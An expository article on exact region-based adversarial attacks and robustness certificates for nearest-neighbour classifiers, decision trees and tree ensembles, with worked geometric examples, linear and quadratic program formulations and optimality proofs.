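# Region-based adversarial attacks on nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests

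## Classifiers that are constant on regions, and why gradient attacks fail on them

A classifier takes a list of numbers describing some case, such as an email or a scanned digit, and returns a label. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests are piecewise constant, which means that each divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and gives every point in a region the same label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that its label changes. Piecewise-constant classifiers make finding one unusually direct, because an attacker who knows the regions can compute the closest point to the original input in each region with a different label, then keep the nearest of these points. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) gave this method its general form in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* and called it the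 region-based attack.

### One picture, four classifiers

A training set in the plane might consist of one point labelled blue, at (0, 0), and two labelled red, at (4, 0) and (0, 4).

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier (k-NN) stores the training points. For a new input, it finds the k stored points closest to it, usually in straight-line distance, and returns the most common label among them. With k = 1, the plane is divided into three Voronoi cells, each containing the places closer to one training point than to either of the others. The border between two cells lies on the line halfway between their points, so the blue cell is the unbounded region where both coordinates are below 2. When k is larger, the regions are Voronoi cells of order k. All the places in one of these cells have the same k nearest training points, and therefore the same vote.

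A decision tree labels an input through a chain of tests, each comparing one feature (one of the input's numbers) with a fixed threshold. The chain ends in a leaf, which holds the label. Two tests are enough here. If the horizontal coordinate is 2 or more, the label is red. Otherwise, the label is blue if the vertical coordinate is below 2 and red if it is 2 or more. The three leaves correspond to three open-ended boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Except for ties on the border, this tree and the 1-NN classifier agree everywhere, although they divide the red area differently.

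A random forest contains many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data. In the formulation of Yang and colleagues, every leaf holds a vector with one number per label. The forest adds up the vectors from the leaves that the input reaches and predicts the label with the largest total. Suppose we add a second tree to the first, with a single test at horizontal coordinate 3. The total can change only where the input crosses a boundary from one of the two trees. A choice of one leaf from each tree is called a leaf tuple, and the forest is constant on the region where the leaves' boxes overlap. Some overlaps are empty. For example, a leaf that requires a horizontal coordinate below 2 cannot overlap with one that requires at least 3.

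Boosted tree ensembles grow their trees one after another. In XGBoost, a popular boosting library, each round adds the tree that most reduces the error left by the earlier trees, with a penalty for large trees (*SHIELD-IDS*, 2026). The training differs from that of a random forest, but the finished model has the same form. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) treats both as sums of leaf values. When there are two labels, a sum above zero gives one label and a sum below zero gives the other.

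### Measuring a small change

We usually measure how "slightly" an input has changed with a norm, which turns the list of changes to its features into a single size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. A change of 3 in one feature and −4 in another has size 7 under L1, 5 under L2 and 4 under L-infinity. The choice of norm affects what the best attack looks like. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, minimising L1 favours changes concentrated in a few features, minimising L2 favours small changes spread over more of them, and minimising L-infinity spreads the change evenly.

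The robustness radius of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the closest point with a different label:

$$\rho(f,x) = \inf\{\|x - x'\| : f(x') \neq f(x)\}.$$

The definition uses "inf" (infimum, the greatest lower bound) because the closest point on the border may still have the old label, in which case the attacker must go slightly past it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) used this definition in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* and explained that if the radius is r, no attack succeeds with a change smaller than r.

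Attackers want the smallest change because changes take effort. Spammers, in Kantchelian and colleagues' example, look for easy edits that get their content past a filter. People who test defences need the smallest change because a weak attack can make a weak defence look strong. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) showed this in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* for three defences that combine k-NN with a neural network. A certifier must guarantee that no attack below a certain size exists, and so needs the exact radius or a lower bound on it.

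How close an attacker can get depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and knowledge matters most for region-based attacks. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, which means every threshold and leaf of a tree or, for k-NN, the training set. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may include a score for each label (score-based access) or just the label (label-only or hard-label access).

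### An attack is not a certificate

In the three-point picture, the 1-NN classifier labels the input (1, −3) blue. If an attacker moves this input straight towards the red training point at (4, 0), the label flips at (2, −2), after an L2 distance of √2 (about 1.41), so the radius is at most √2. Any successful attack gives such an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it.

A certificate is a proof that no point within a given distance of the input has a different label, so that distance is a lower bound on the radius. Every point closer than 1 to (1, −3) has both coordinates below 2 and so lies in the blue cell, which means the radius is at least 1. Moving the input 1 to the right brings it to the border at (2, −3), so the radius is also at most 1, and therefore exactly 1. Dragging the input towards the red point gave an estimate that was 41 per cent too high.

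A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that for neural networks a large gap remained between the bounds from the best attacks and those from the best computable certificates. Piecewise-constant classifiers are appealing because their geometry can be used to close this gap, at least while the number of regions stays manageable.

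### Convex regions and the programs that search them

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, for example, but a crescent is not. The red area in the picture is not convex, because (3, −3) and (−3, 3) are both red but their midpoint, (0, 0), is blue. Each individual red Voronoi cell is convex, however. The cell around (4, 0), for instance, consists of the points (u, v) with u ≥ 2 and u ≥ v. A region defined by finitely many linear inequalities in this way is a convex polyhedron. It can have any number of dimensions and can be unbounded.

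If a point in a convex set is closer to the input than all nearby points in the set, it is the closest point in the whole set. A search that keeps moving closer to the input therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is closest only among its neighbours.

For the L2 norm, finding the closest point of the cell means minimising (u − 1)² + (v + 3)² subject to u ≥ 2 and u ≥ v. This is a quadratic program: the quantity to minimise contains squares, while the constraints are linear. Its solution is (2, −3), at distance 1. A linear program has no squares anywhere, and the L-infinity norm leads to one by way of an extra variable t that stands for the largest change:

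$$\text{minimise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad -t \le u-1 \le t,\quad -t \le v+3 \le t,\quad u \ge 2,\quad u \ge v.$$

The answer is again 1, but now every point from (2, −4) to (2, −2) attains it. The straight drag that was 41 per cent too long in L2 is therefore optimal in L-infinity. UCSD ML, the machine-learning group behind the region-based attack, explains in its blog post *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* that L1 also leads to a linear program. Standard solvers handle both kinds of program in time that grows polynomially with the number of variables and constraints. Yang and colleagues proved that k-NN and tree ensembles always divide the input space into convex polyhedra, so solving one such program per region finds the smallest change.

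### No slope to follow

Attacks on neural networks rarely look at regions. A network computes continuous scores, and the attacker defines a loss, a number that rises as the network does worse on the true label. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per feature. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM for short, moves every feature by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

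$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this sort and pulls the result back whenever it strays outside the permitted distance.

The loss of a piecewise-constant classifier has the same value throughout a region, so its gradient there is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a gradient-sign attack returns the input unchanged. At a border the output jumps and the gradient is undefined, but borders have no area or volume, so an input practically never lies on one. Using a forest's scores instead of its labels does not help, because the sum of leaf values is also constant between borders.

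The gradient of a random forest is zero almost everywhere. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which proposes a label-only attack for tabular data, incorrectly calls it undefined almost everywhere. An undefined gradient would stop a gradient attack with an error, whereas a zero gradient lets the attack run to the end, and the classifier appears to have withstood it. *Soft Learning* (2026) includes a theorem on "partial adversarial immunity", to the effect that a perturbation too small to leave the region cannot change the label. That is true, but an input may lie a thousandth of a unit from the border, so even a tiny perturbation could leave the region. The paper itself limits the immunity to white-box gradient attacks.

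Attacks that estimate gradients from the model's outputs also fail when those outputs are constant around the input. ZOO, a score-based attack, changes one feature at a time by a small amount and divides the change in loss by that amount. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested it on an XGBoost model that detects phishing addresses, averaging the model's accuracy over perturbations of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average was 0.980 under ZOO, compared with 0.981 on unperturbed inputs. Square Attack, which makes random jumps and keeps those that raise the loss, lowered the average to 0.362 with 150 queries, compared with ZOO's 980 per perturbation size. In a separate test, raising ZOO's step count from 20 to 200 made no difference.

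These results come from single runs on 300 test inputs, and they show that gradient estimates can sometimes help an attack. On network-traffic records, ZOO lowered XGBoost's score from 0.974 to 0.886, presumably because some of its small input changes crossed a threshold. Square Attack lowered it further, to 0.299, on the same data.

### Earlier attacks

Before the region-based attack, researchers had several ways around the missing gradient, and these serve as the baselines in later comparisons.

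The oldest idea for attacking k-NN is to drag the input towards a training point with another label, as in the picture. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri describe a direct attack that moves the input a set distance towards the closest such point. (Their printed formula has its sign reversed and would push the input away.) Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, tried every training point of another class and kept the shortest successful drag. They believed this was optimal for k = 1, but the input at (1, −3) is a counterexample, and Wang, Liu and colleagues proved that the result can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

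The same 2019 paper contains a cruder baseline, the mean attack. It picks the class whose average training point is closest to the input and moves the input towards that average, using a binary search to find where the label first changes.

Another approach replaces the classifier with a smooth substitute. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) let every training point vote, with a weight that decays exponentially with its squared distance from the input, so that the substitute has a usable gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner instead softened the cut-off that decides which points count as neighbours. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the substitute and hopes the result also fools the original classifier. The method is fast, but the substitute's closest border may not be the original's.

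Papernot and colleagues attack decision trees by searching the tree. Their algorithm starts at the leaf that the input reaches and climbs towards the root until it finds a nearby branch containing a leaf with another label. It then changes the input's features to satisfy the tests on the path to that leaf. Leaves that are close in the tree can be far apart in the input space, and the algorithm does not try to minimise the change.

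Label-only attacks need no knowledge of the model, so they apply to all four classifiers. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) searches over directions instead of points. It defines g(θ) as the distance from the input to the first change of label along direction θ, and measures it by binary search. Although the label changes abruptly, g usually varies smoothly with θ. From (1, −3), the border is 1.41 away at 45 degrees, and the distance shrinks steadily to 1 as the direction turns towards the horizontal. The attack estimates the slope of g from small random changes to θ, then moves θ to reduce g. *Sign-OPT* (2019) keeps the same formulation but saves most of the queries by checking only whether a change of direction makes the distance longer or shorter, which takes a single query. The 2018 paper's convergence guarantee assumes a smooth border, but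 boxes and Voronoi cells have corners. Even with a smooth border, it guarantees only a direction where the slope of g is close to zero, and a quite different direction may give a shorter distance.

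## The exact attack and the proof that it is optimal

Attacks that move an input towards a training point, climb a decision tree or adjust a direction can stop at a point that is further from the input than necessary. The exact region-based attack avoids this by finding the closest point in each region with a different label. It needs a complete list of the regions in a form that a solver can use.

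### Decompositions

An (s, m)-decomposition partitions the input space into s convex polyhedra, $P_1, \dots, P_s$, each described by at most m linear constraints. Yang and colleagues say that a classifier $f$ is (s, m)-decomposable if it has such a decomposition in which every point of $P_i$ receives the same label, $y_i$.

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box-shaped region, and each test on the path to the leaf adds one linear inequality to the region's description. A tree with L leaves and at most D tests on any path is therefore (L, D)-decomposable.

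The tree in the three-point picture has three leaves and at most two tests per path, so it is (3, 2)-decomposable. The 1-NN classifier in the same picture also has three regions with two constraints each. Its regions differ from the tree's, but the two classifiers assign the same labels except on the border, so the attack finds the same distance with either set of regions. The choice of decomposition affects how much computation the attack needs, but not the distance it finds. Nearest-neighbour classifiers with larger k and tree ensembles often have far more regions.

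### One program per region

Write $x$ for the input and $z$ for a candidate adversarial example. The attack solves

$$\min_{i:\,y_i \neq f(x)} \;\; \min_{z \in P_i} \; \|x - z\|.$$

The inner minimum deals with one region, and the outer minimum picks the best result among all the regions with a different label.

Solvers need the inner problem in a standard form. Suppose there are d features, and collect the constraints of region i into a matrix inequality $A_i z \le b_i$, with one row per constraint. For the L-infinity norm, t again stands for the largest change:

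$$\text{minimise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_i z \le b_i, \quad -t \le z_j - x_j \le t \;\; \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d.$$

This linear program has d + 1 variables and m + 2d constraints. For L1, every feature gets its own bound:

$$\text{minimise } t_1 + \dots + t_d \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_i z \le b_i, \quad -t_j \le z_j - x_j \le t_j \;\; \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d.$$

Each $t_j$ must be at least as large as the absolute change to feature j. Minimising the sum pushes it down to exactly that value, so the total equals the L1 norm. The program has 2d variables and again m + 2d constraints. L2 needs no extra variables, only a quadratic objective:

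$$\text{minimise } \sum_{j=1}^{d} (z_j - x_j)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_i z \le b_i.$$

The point with the smallest squared distance also has the smallest distance, so the attack can leave the square root until the end.

### A tree worked by hand

Consider a tree with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It first tests whether $x_1$ is at most 0.5. If so, it compares $x_2$ with 0.55, and otherwise it compares $x_2$ with 0.4. The four leaves are these boxes:

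- A: $x_1 \le 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 0.55$, label 0
- B: $x_1 \le 0.5$ and $x_2 > 0.55$, label 1
- C: $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 0.4$, label 0
- D: $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 > 0.4$, label 1

The input (0.3, 0.2) lies in A and has label 0. The attack skips C, which has the same label, and solves one program for B and one for D. Reaching B requires raising $x_2$ to 0.55, while $x_1$ can stay at 0.3. Reaching D requires raising both features by 0.2.

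| Box | Closest point | Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0.3, 0.55) | (0, 0.35) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.283 | 0.20 |

The robustness radius is therefore 0.35 under L1, 0.283 under L2 and 0.2 under L-infinity. The optimal attack moves to B under L1, which measures total change, and to D under L-infinity, which measures the largest single change.

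No solver was necessary here, because each constraint involves only one feature. Clipping each feature to the box's range gives the closest point in the box. It raises values below the range to the lower limit, reduces values above it to the upper limit, and leaves values inside it unchanged. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, write this as the median of the feature's value and the two limits.

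They study how to tell someone what would have changed a model's decision, for instance how much more income would have got a refused loan approved. This is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example, and they arrive at the same search through the leaves. They also state that the solution for an axis-aligned tree (one whose tests each use a single feature) is the same under L1, squared L2 or any weighted sum of the two. That is true within one box, where the clipped point is the closest under all of them, but false across boxes, as the table shows. If we measure distance as $\lambda_1$ times the L1 distance plus $\lambda_2$ times the squared L2 distance, B is closer when $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.85$\lambda_2$, and D is closer when it is smaller.

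Clipping takes time proportional to d, so searching all the leaves takes time proportional to d times the number of leaves, as *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) points out. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removed the factor d for the L-infinity norm. Each test on the way down narrows the box in only one feature, so the algorithm can update the distance in one step instead of going through all the features again. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to other norms. Under L2, turning right at the root of the example tree requires a change of 0.2 in one feature. The second test requires a change of 0.2 in the other feature, which brings the distance to $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.283. The algorithm can find the exact radius by visiting each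 node of the tree once.

### The proof

Yang and colleagues prove that if $f$ is (s, m)-decomposable, the region-based attack finds an optimal adversarial example under L1, L2 or L-infinity in time s · poly(m, d), where poly(m, d) is a polynomial in the number of constraints m and the number of features d.

For optimality, let $I$ be the set of regions whose label differs from $f(x)$. Every point of the input space lies in some region, and each region has a single label. The points with a different label are therefore exactly the points of the regions in $I$, which gives

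$$\rho(f,x) \;=\; \inf_{z \,\in\, \bigcup_{i \in I} P_i} \|x - z\| \;=\; \min_{i \in I} \; \inf_{z \in P_i} \|x - z\|.$$

The second step holds because the distance to a finite collection of sets is the distance to the nearest of them. The attack computes the right-hand side, apart from a detail about borders discussed below.

Nothing so far depends on the regions being convex. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that the same argument works for any tree that sends each input to a single leaf, however complicated its tests. Convexity matters only for the running time. Each program has at most 2d variables and m + 2d constraints, so standard methods such as interior-point algorithms solve it in time polynomial in m and d. The attack solves at most s programs, so multiplying the time for one program by s gives the bound.

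The running time is s times a polynomial, so the attack can be slow when s is large. If k is fixed for a nearest-neighbour classifier, or the number of trees is fixed for an ensemble of trees of polynomial size, then s is polynomial in the number of training points, and so is the total running time. The theorem does not guarantee this when k or the number of trees grows. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the individual programs were quick to solve and that the total running time depended mainly on the number of regions.

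The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas solvers work with rounded numbers. Yang and colleagues scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1 to keep rounding errors from affecting their results.

### Why the output is also a certificate

Unlike an ordinary attack, the exact region-based attack also gives a lower bound on the radius, because it searches everywhere a closer adversarial example could be. In the L-infinity example, reaching any point of B requires changing $x_2$ by more than 0.35, and reaching any point of D requires changing both features by more than 0.2. B and D contain all the points with label 1, so no change of 0.2 or less can produce an adversarial example.

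The guarantee holds only if the attacker finishes the list of regions. Suppose an attacker measuring in L1 checks D and then runs out of time. The result, 0.4, is an upper bound on the radius, but not the radius itself, since B is only 0.35 away. The unfinished search also gives no lower bound, because an unchecked region could be arbitrarily close.

Exact search can also be used to test claims about faster methods. Feature Tweaking, an approximate method for tree ensembles, was claimed by its inventors to be optimal for a single tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared it with their exact search on axis-aligned trees, using 20 inputs per class. On a breast-cancer dataset, Feature Tweaking had an average L2 cost of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the exact search. On a credit dataset, it reached the required label for only 22 per cent of the inputs, whereas the exact search always reached it.

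Some users only want to know whether any attack of a given size ε exists, rather than the radius itself. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes this question as potentially much easier than finding the smallest attack. The search can ignore every region further away than ε and stop at the first one within reach that has a different label. However, Chen and colleagues point out that answers to the yes-or-no question also give the radius, by binary search. If the radius is known to lie between 0 and 1, ten such answers locate it to within a thousandth. The yes-or-no question can therefore be easier by a modest factor, but it is still intractable in general when finding the radius is.

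A certificate of this kind concerns only the stability of the label, not its correctness. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to every input, which makes it perfectly stable but useless. The region-based attack finds no region with a different label, so the radius is infinite. For this reason, Calzavara and colleagues count a classifier as robust on an input only if its label is also correct, and Yang and colleagues measure attacks only on correctly classified inputs.

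### Aiming for a particular label

Some attackers need one specific label. For example, someone altering a scanned cheque may want the classifier to read a 1 as a 7. The targeted attack searches only the regions with the desired label, and the proof still holds with $I$ redefined as the set of those regions. This attack can be much faster than the untargeted one because it may search far fewer regions. The smallest targeted distance over all the other labels is the ordinary robustness radius. With only two labels, the two attacks are identical.

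Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada extend the tree search to accept any label from a chosen set, or to minimise the distance plus a penalty that depends on the label. The search can also return the best point from every suitable leaf, sorted by distance, which gives the user several quite different ways to reach the same outcome.

### Trees with oblique splits

An oblique tree, which Yang and colleagues call a linear decision tree, can combine several features in one test, such as whether $x_1 + 2x_2$ is at most 1.2. The borders between its regions can therefore run at any angle. Each test is still a linear inequality, so each leaf still corresponds to a convex polyhedron with at most D constraints, and the theorem applies unchanged.

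Clipping no longer works, because how much one feature must change depends on the others. For example, a tree with only the test above might give label 0 to inputs that pass and label 1 to the rest. The input (0.3, 0.2) has $x_1 + 2x_2 = 0.7$, so the sum must rise by 0.5.

- Under L1, the cheapest way is to put all the change into $x_2$, which counts double. The closest point is (0.3, 0.45), at distance 0.25.
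- Under L2, the best change is in proportion to the weights. The closest point is (0.4, 0.4), at distance 0.224.
- Under L-infinity, both features should rise by the same amount. The closest point is about (0.467, 0.367), at distance 0.167.

The region now has a different closest point for each of the three norms, whereas in a box the clipped point is closest under all three. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) uses a formula for the distance to a single flat border as a shortcut. The distance is the required rise, here 0.5, divided by a measure of the test's weights: the largest absolute weight for L1 (2), their Euclidean length for L2 (√5) and the sum of their absolute values for L-infinity (3). When a leaf lies behind several oblique tests, applying the formula to any one violated test gives only a lower bound on the distance to the leaf,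 since the closest point on that border may violate another test. The attack must then solve the full linear or quadratic program.

These programs are quick to solve in practice. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada trained an oblique tree on MNIST, a set of scanned digits with 784 pixels each, and their exact search took an average of 40 milliseconds per input under L2 and 580 under L1. Oblique trees have few leaves compared with axis-aligned ones, which helped keep the search fast.

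### Points on the border

The table above gives (0.5, 0.4) as the closest point of D. But this point is not in D, because D requires $x_1$ to be above 0.5 and $x_2$ to be above 0.4. It belongs to A and has label 0, so an attack that submits it fails.

This happens because a solver cannot handle a strict inequality such as $x_1 > 0.5$ and uses $x_1 \ge 0.5$ instead. In the published proof, Yang and colleagues refer to the closest point in each region, but a region with strict inequalities may not have one. For example, D contains points at L-infinity distances 0.21, 0.201, 0.2001 and so on from the input, but none at 0.2.

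Relaxing the inequalities leaves the distance unchanged, provided that the original region is not empty. Take any point $w$ that the relaxation adds and any point $p$ of the original region. Every point on the segment between them, other than $w$, satisfies all the strict inequalities. The original region therefore contains points as close to $w$ as we like, so the solver's minimum equals the infimum, which repairs the proof.

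The attacker must nudge both features past the border to get a working adversarial example here. The point (0.500001, 0.400001) has label 1, but nudging only $x_1$ leads to C and nudging only $x_2$ leads to A, both of which have label 0. Calzavara and colleagues add a small ε to the change whenever a feature has to cross a strict threshold from below. They add nothing when it crosses from above, because the upper limit of a box belongs to the box. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) deals with boosted ensembles of one-test trees and makes the nudge as small as the computer's precision allows, since rounding would erase a smaller one. For example, neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so software that stores features in this format would lose a nudge of 10⁻⁹.

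Nudging the point after the search is not enough when the original region is empty. Suppose a leaf in one tree of an ensemble requires $x_1 \le 0.5$ and a leaf in another tree requires $x_1 > 0.5$. No input can reach both leaves, but after relaxation their boxes share the line $x_1 = 0.5$. If the two leaves' values add up to a different label, the attack may return a point on this line as an adversarial example and report too small a radius. This is probably not rare, because Calzavara and colleagues observed that the trees of ordinary random forests often learn the same thresholds.

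One remedy is to put the margin into the program itself and require $x_1 \ge 0.5 + \varepsilon$, which leaves the false region empty. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada shrink leaves in this way for a different purpose, to find points safely inside the target class. But the margin may also eliminate a real region thinner than ε, and the reported radius could then be too large to serve as a certificate. For axis-aligned trees, Chen and colleagues avoid both errors by tracking which end of each interval belongs to the box and counting two boxes as overlapping only if they share a point.

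### Ties

Two regions can be equally close to the input. If the input in the four-box example were (0.35, 0.2), both B and D would be 0.35 away under L1. The attack may return the closest point in either region, and the radius is the same.

An exact attack on a forest must break ties in the vote the same way the classifier does, because a tie can fill an entire region. If two trees vote for different labels throughout a box, the tie-breaking rule decides the label of the whole box, and the radius may depend on it. The same happens in k-NN when k is even. Calzavara and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming two labels and an odd number of trees. In 1-NN, ties occur only on the borders between cells, where an input is equally far from two training points, and the rule doesn't affect the radius as long as the cells on both sides have some interior.

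### Inputs that must stay within a range

The closest point in a region may not be a valid input. Pixel values, for instance, usually have to lie between 0 and 1. These limits add at most two linear constraints per feature, so each region is still a convex polyhedron, and the proof still holds with the set of valid inputs in place of the whole space.

Restricting the attacker never reduces the radius. If $x_2$ can be at most 0.5 in the four-box example, B becomes unreachable and the L1 radius rises from 0.35 to 0.4. If $x_1$ cannot change at all, D becomes unreachable and the L-infinity radius rises from 0.2 to 0.35. A radius computed without restrictions is therefore a lower bound on the radius for a restricted attacker, although it may be lower than the true radius.

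Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada show how much this can matter with a tree that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 25-year-old man whom the tree placed below that line, the closest point on the other side had a different race and native country. When they fixed race, sex and native country, the search changed his education, marital status and working hours instead. One-way limits, such as the rule that a person's age can only go up, are also linear.

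Categorical features are harder to handle because a point halfway between two occupations has no meaning. Encoding each category as a variable that must be 0 or 1 turns the inner problem into a mixed-integer program, and such programs have no known polynomial-time solution in general. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that ignoring the 0-or-1 requirement and rounding the answer could give a point that was far from optimal or even outside the target class. For an axis-aligned tree, the search can try every category of each variable in turn, provided that the cost is a sum over separate features.

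### Comparison with ReLU networks

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network also divides the input space into convex polyhedra, one for each feasible pattern of active and inactive units. Its scores are linear on each polyhedron, whereas a tree's are constant, so gradient attacks have a slope to follow and the label can change inside a polyhedron. Finding the exact radius is NP-complete under L-infinity, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. GeoCert, an algorithm by Jordan and colleagues, starts from the polyhedron that contains the input and works outwards, always crossing the nearest unexplored face, until the nearest face lies on the decision boundary. If stopped early, it still gives a lower bound on the radius, whereas an unfinished region-based attack gives only an upper bound. On a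 small network with 70 hidden units that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, GeoCert found the exact L-infinity radius in 1.3 seconds per image on average. On another network, with three hidden layers of 20 units each, five minutes per image was not enough.

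## Nearest neighbours: one neighbour is easy, several are not

A 1-NN classifier has only one region per training point, called its Voronoi cell. With n training points, each cell is defined by at most n − 1 linear constraints, one for each other point. The boundary of each constraint is the bisector, the flat surface halfway between the two points. With three neighbours instead of one, the same training set can produce millions of regions.

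### The quadratic program for one neighbour

Wang and colleagues manage with fewer constraints than the full cell has. Write $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for the training points that share the input's label (the own-class points) and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ for all the others. The label changes once some $q_j$ is closer than every own-class point. It makes no difference whether another $q$ is closer still, so the attacker can leave out the bisectors between other-class points. For each $q_j$, the attack looks for the smallest change δ to the input x:

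$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x+\delta-q_j\|^2 \le \|x+\delta-p_i\|^2 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The constraints look quadratic, but the square of $x+\delta$ appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is linear in δ:

$$(q_j-p_i)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; h_{ij}, \qquad h_{ij}=\tfrac12\left(\|x-q_j\|^2-\|x-p_i\|^2\right).$$

The regions of these programs overlap, unlike Voronoi cells. Together they still cover exactly the points whose label differs from the input's, apart from ties, so the smallest of the programs' minima is the robustness radius.

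If the input is (0, 0), with an own-class point at (0, 1) and an other-class point at (2, 0), the attacker solves one program with one constraint, $2\delta_1-\delta_2\ge 1.5$. Moving the input straight towards (2, 0) satisfies the constraint at (0.75, 0), a distance of 0.75. The optimum is (0.6, −0.3), at a distance of 0.671. This is where the perpendicular from the input meets the bisector of the two points, so the attacker moves away from the own-class point as well as towards the other one.

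The drag can do much worse. If the other-class point is at (0.1, 1) instead, right beside the own-class point, the bisector is the vertical line at 0.05. The optimal attack moves the input 0.05 to the right, whereas the drag moves it almost straight up and takes 0.502 to reach the line. The ratio of the drag's distance to the optimal distance can be made as large as we like by moving the two training points closer together.

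Adding a second own-class point at (0, −1) to the first example rules out the old optimum (0.6, −0.3), which is closer to the new point than to (2, 0). The program gains the constraint $2\delta_1+\delta_2\ge 1.5$, and its solution moves to (0.75, 0), the corner where the two bisectors meet. The drag happens to be optimal here. An attacker who only checked the closest point on each bisector would miss the corner.

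Three groups reached the exact 1-NN attack around 2019. Yang and colleagues obtained it as a special case of their general method, and they credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with introducing it independently. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) projects points onto Voronoi cells with a quadratic program, but does so to train neural networks. Training against attacks normally lets the simulated attacker move each training image by up to a fixed distance, whereas their method lets it move the image anywhere in the image's Voronoi cell. For speed, their implementation keeps only the constraints from the ten nearest images of each other class, and it stops at the border of the cell instead of projecting. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) still attacked nearest neighbours with a heuristic, which repeatedly moved the input away from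 neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes.

### Lower bounds from the dual

Every quadratic program of this kind has a dual, a companion problem whose solutions bound the original from below. The dual has one multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ for each own-class point:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \lambda_i h_{ij} - \tfrac12\|v\|^2, \qquad \text{where } v=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_j-p_i).$$

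The bound takes two steps to prove. Multiply each constraint by its $\lambda_i$ and add them up, which gives $v\cdot\delta\ge\sum_i\lambda_i h_{ij}$ for every successful δ. Since $v\cdot\delta$ is never more than $\tfrac12\|v\|^2+\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$, it follows that

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i\lambda_i h_{ij}-\tfrac12\|v\|^2.$$

Any choice of non-negative multipliers therefore gives a lower bound on the size of an attack through $q_j$. If no own-class point coincides with $q_j$, the best choice gives a bound equal to the size of the smallest such attack, and the optimal change is v. In the example with one own-class point, the best multiplier is 0.3, which gives v = 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.6, −0.3), the optimum found above.

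The simplest lower bound uses one multiplier at a time and sets the rest to zero. Its best value corresponds to the distance from the input to a single bisector:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\max(h_{ij},0)}{\|q_j-p_i\|}.$$

An attack through $q_j$ must get past all of its bisectors, so it has to travel at least as far as the most distant one. An attacker is free to choose $q_j$, so the bound for the classifier is the smallest of these distances:

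$$\rho(f,x)\;\ge\;\min_j\,\max_i\,C_{ij}.$$

This formula uses only the distances between points and needs no solver. With one own-class point, it gives 0.671, the exact radius. With two, the radius rises to 0.75, but the formula still gives 0.671 because each bisector is that far away. The bound uses each bisector separately, but the attacker has to cross both, and the nearest place to do so is the corner where they meet.

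Using more multipliers tightens the bound. Wang and colleagues solve the dual by greedy coordinate ascent, which repeatedly picks the multiplier expected to raise the bound most and sets it to its best value while holding the others fixed. In the example with two own-class points, the lower bound rises from 0.671 to 0.722, 0.740 and 0.746 over the first four updates, approaching 0.75. The method suits this problem because a multiplier is positive only if the optimum lies on its bisector, and the optimum usually lies on few bisectors. In 100 programs from the MNIST digits, Wang and colleagues found that on average about 50 of some 7,600 multipliers were positive.

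An unfinished search alone gives only an upper bound on the radius, but the dual also provides a lower bound. For 1-NN, the single-bisector formula gives a lower bound on the distance to each unsearched region. The smallest of these bounds and the minimum distances already computed is a lower bound on the radius, so the attacker can stop at any time and still have both bounds.
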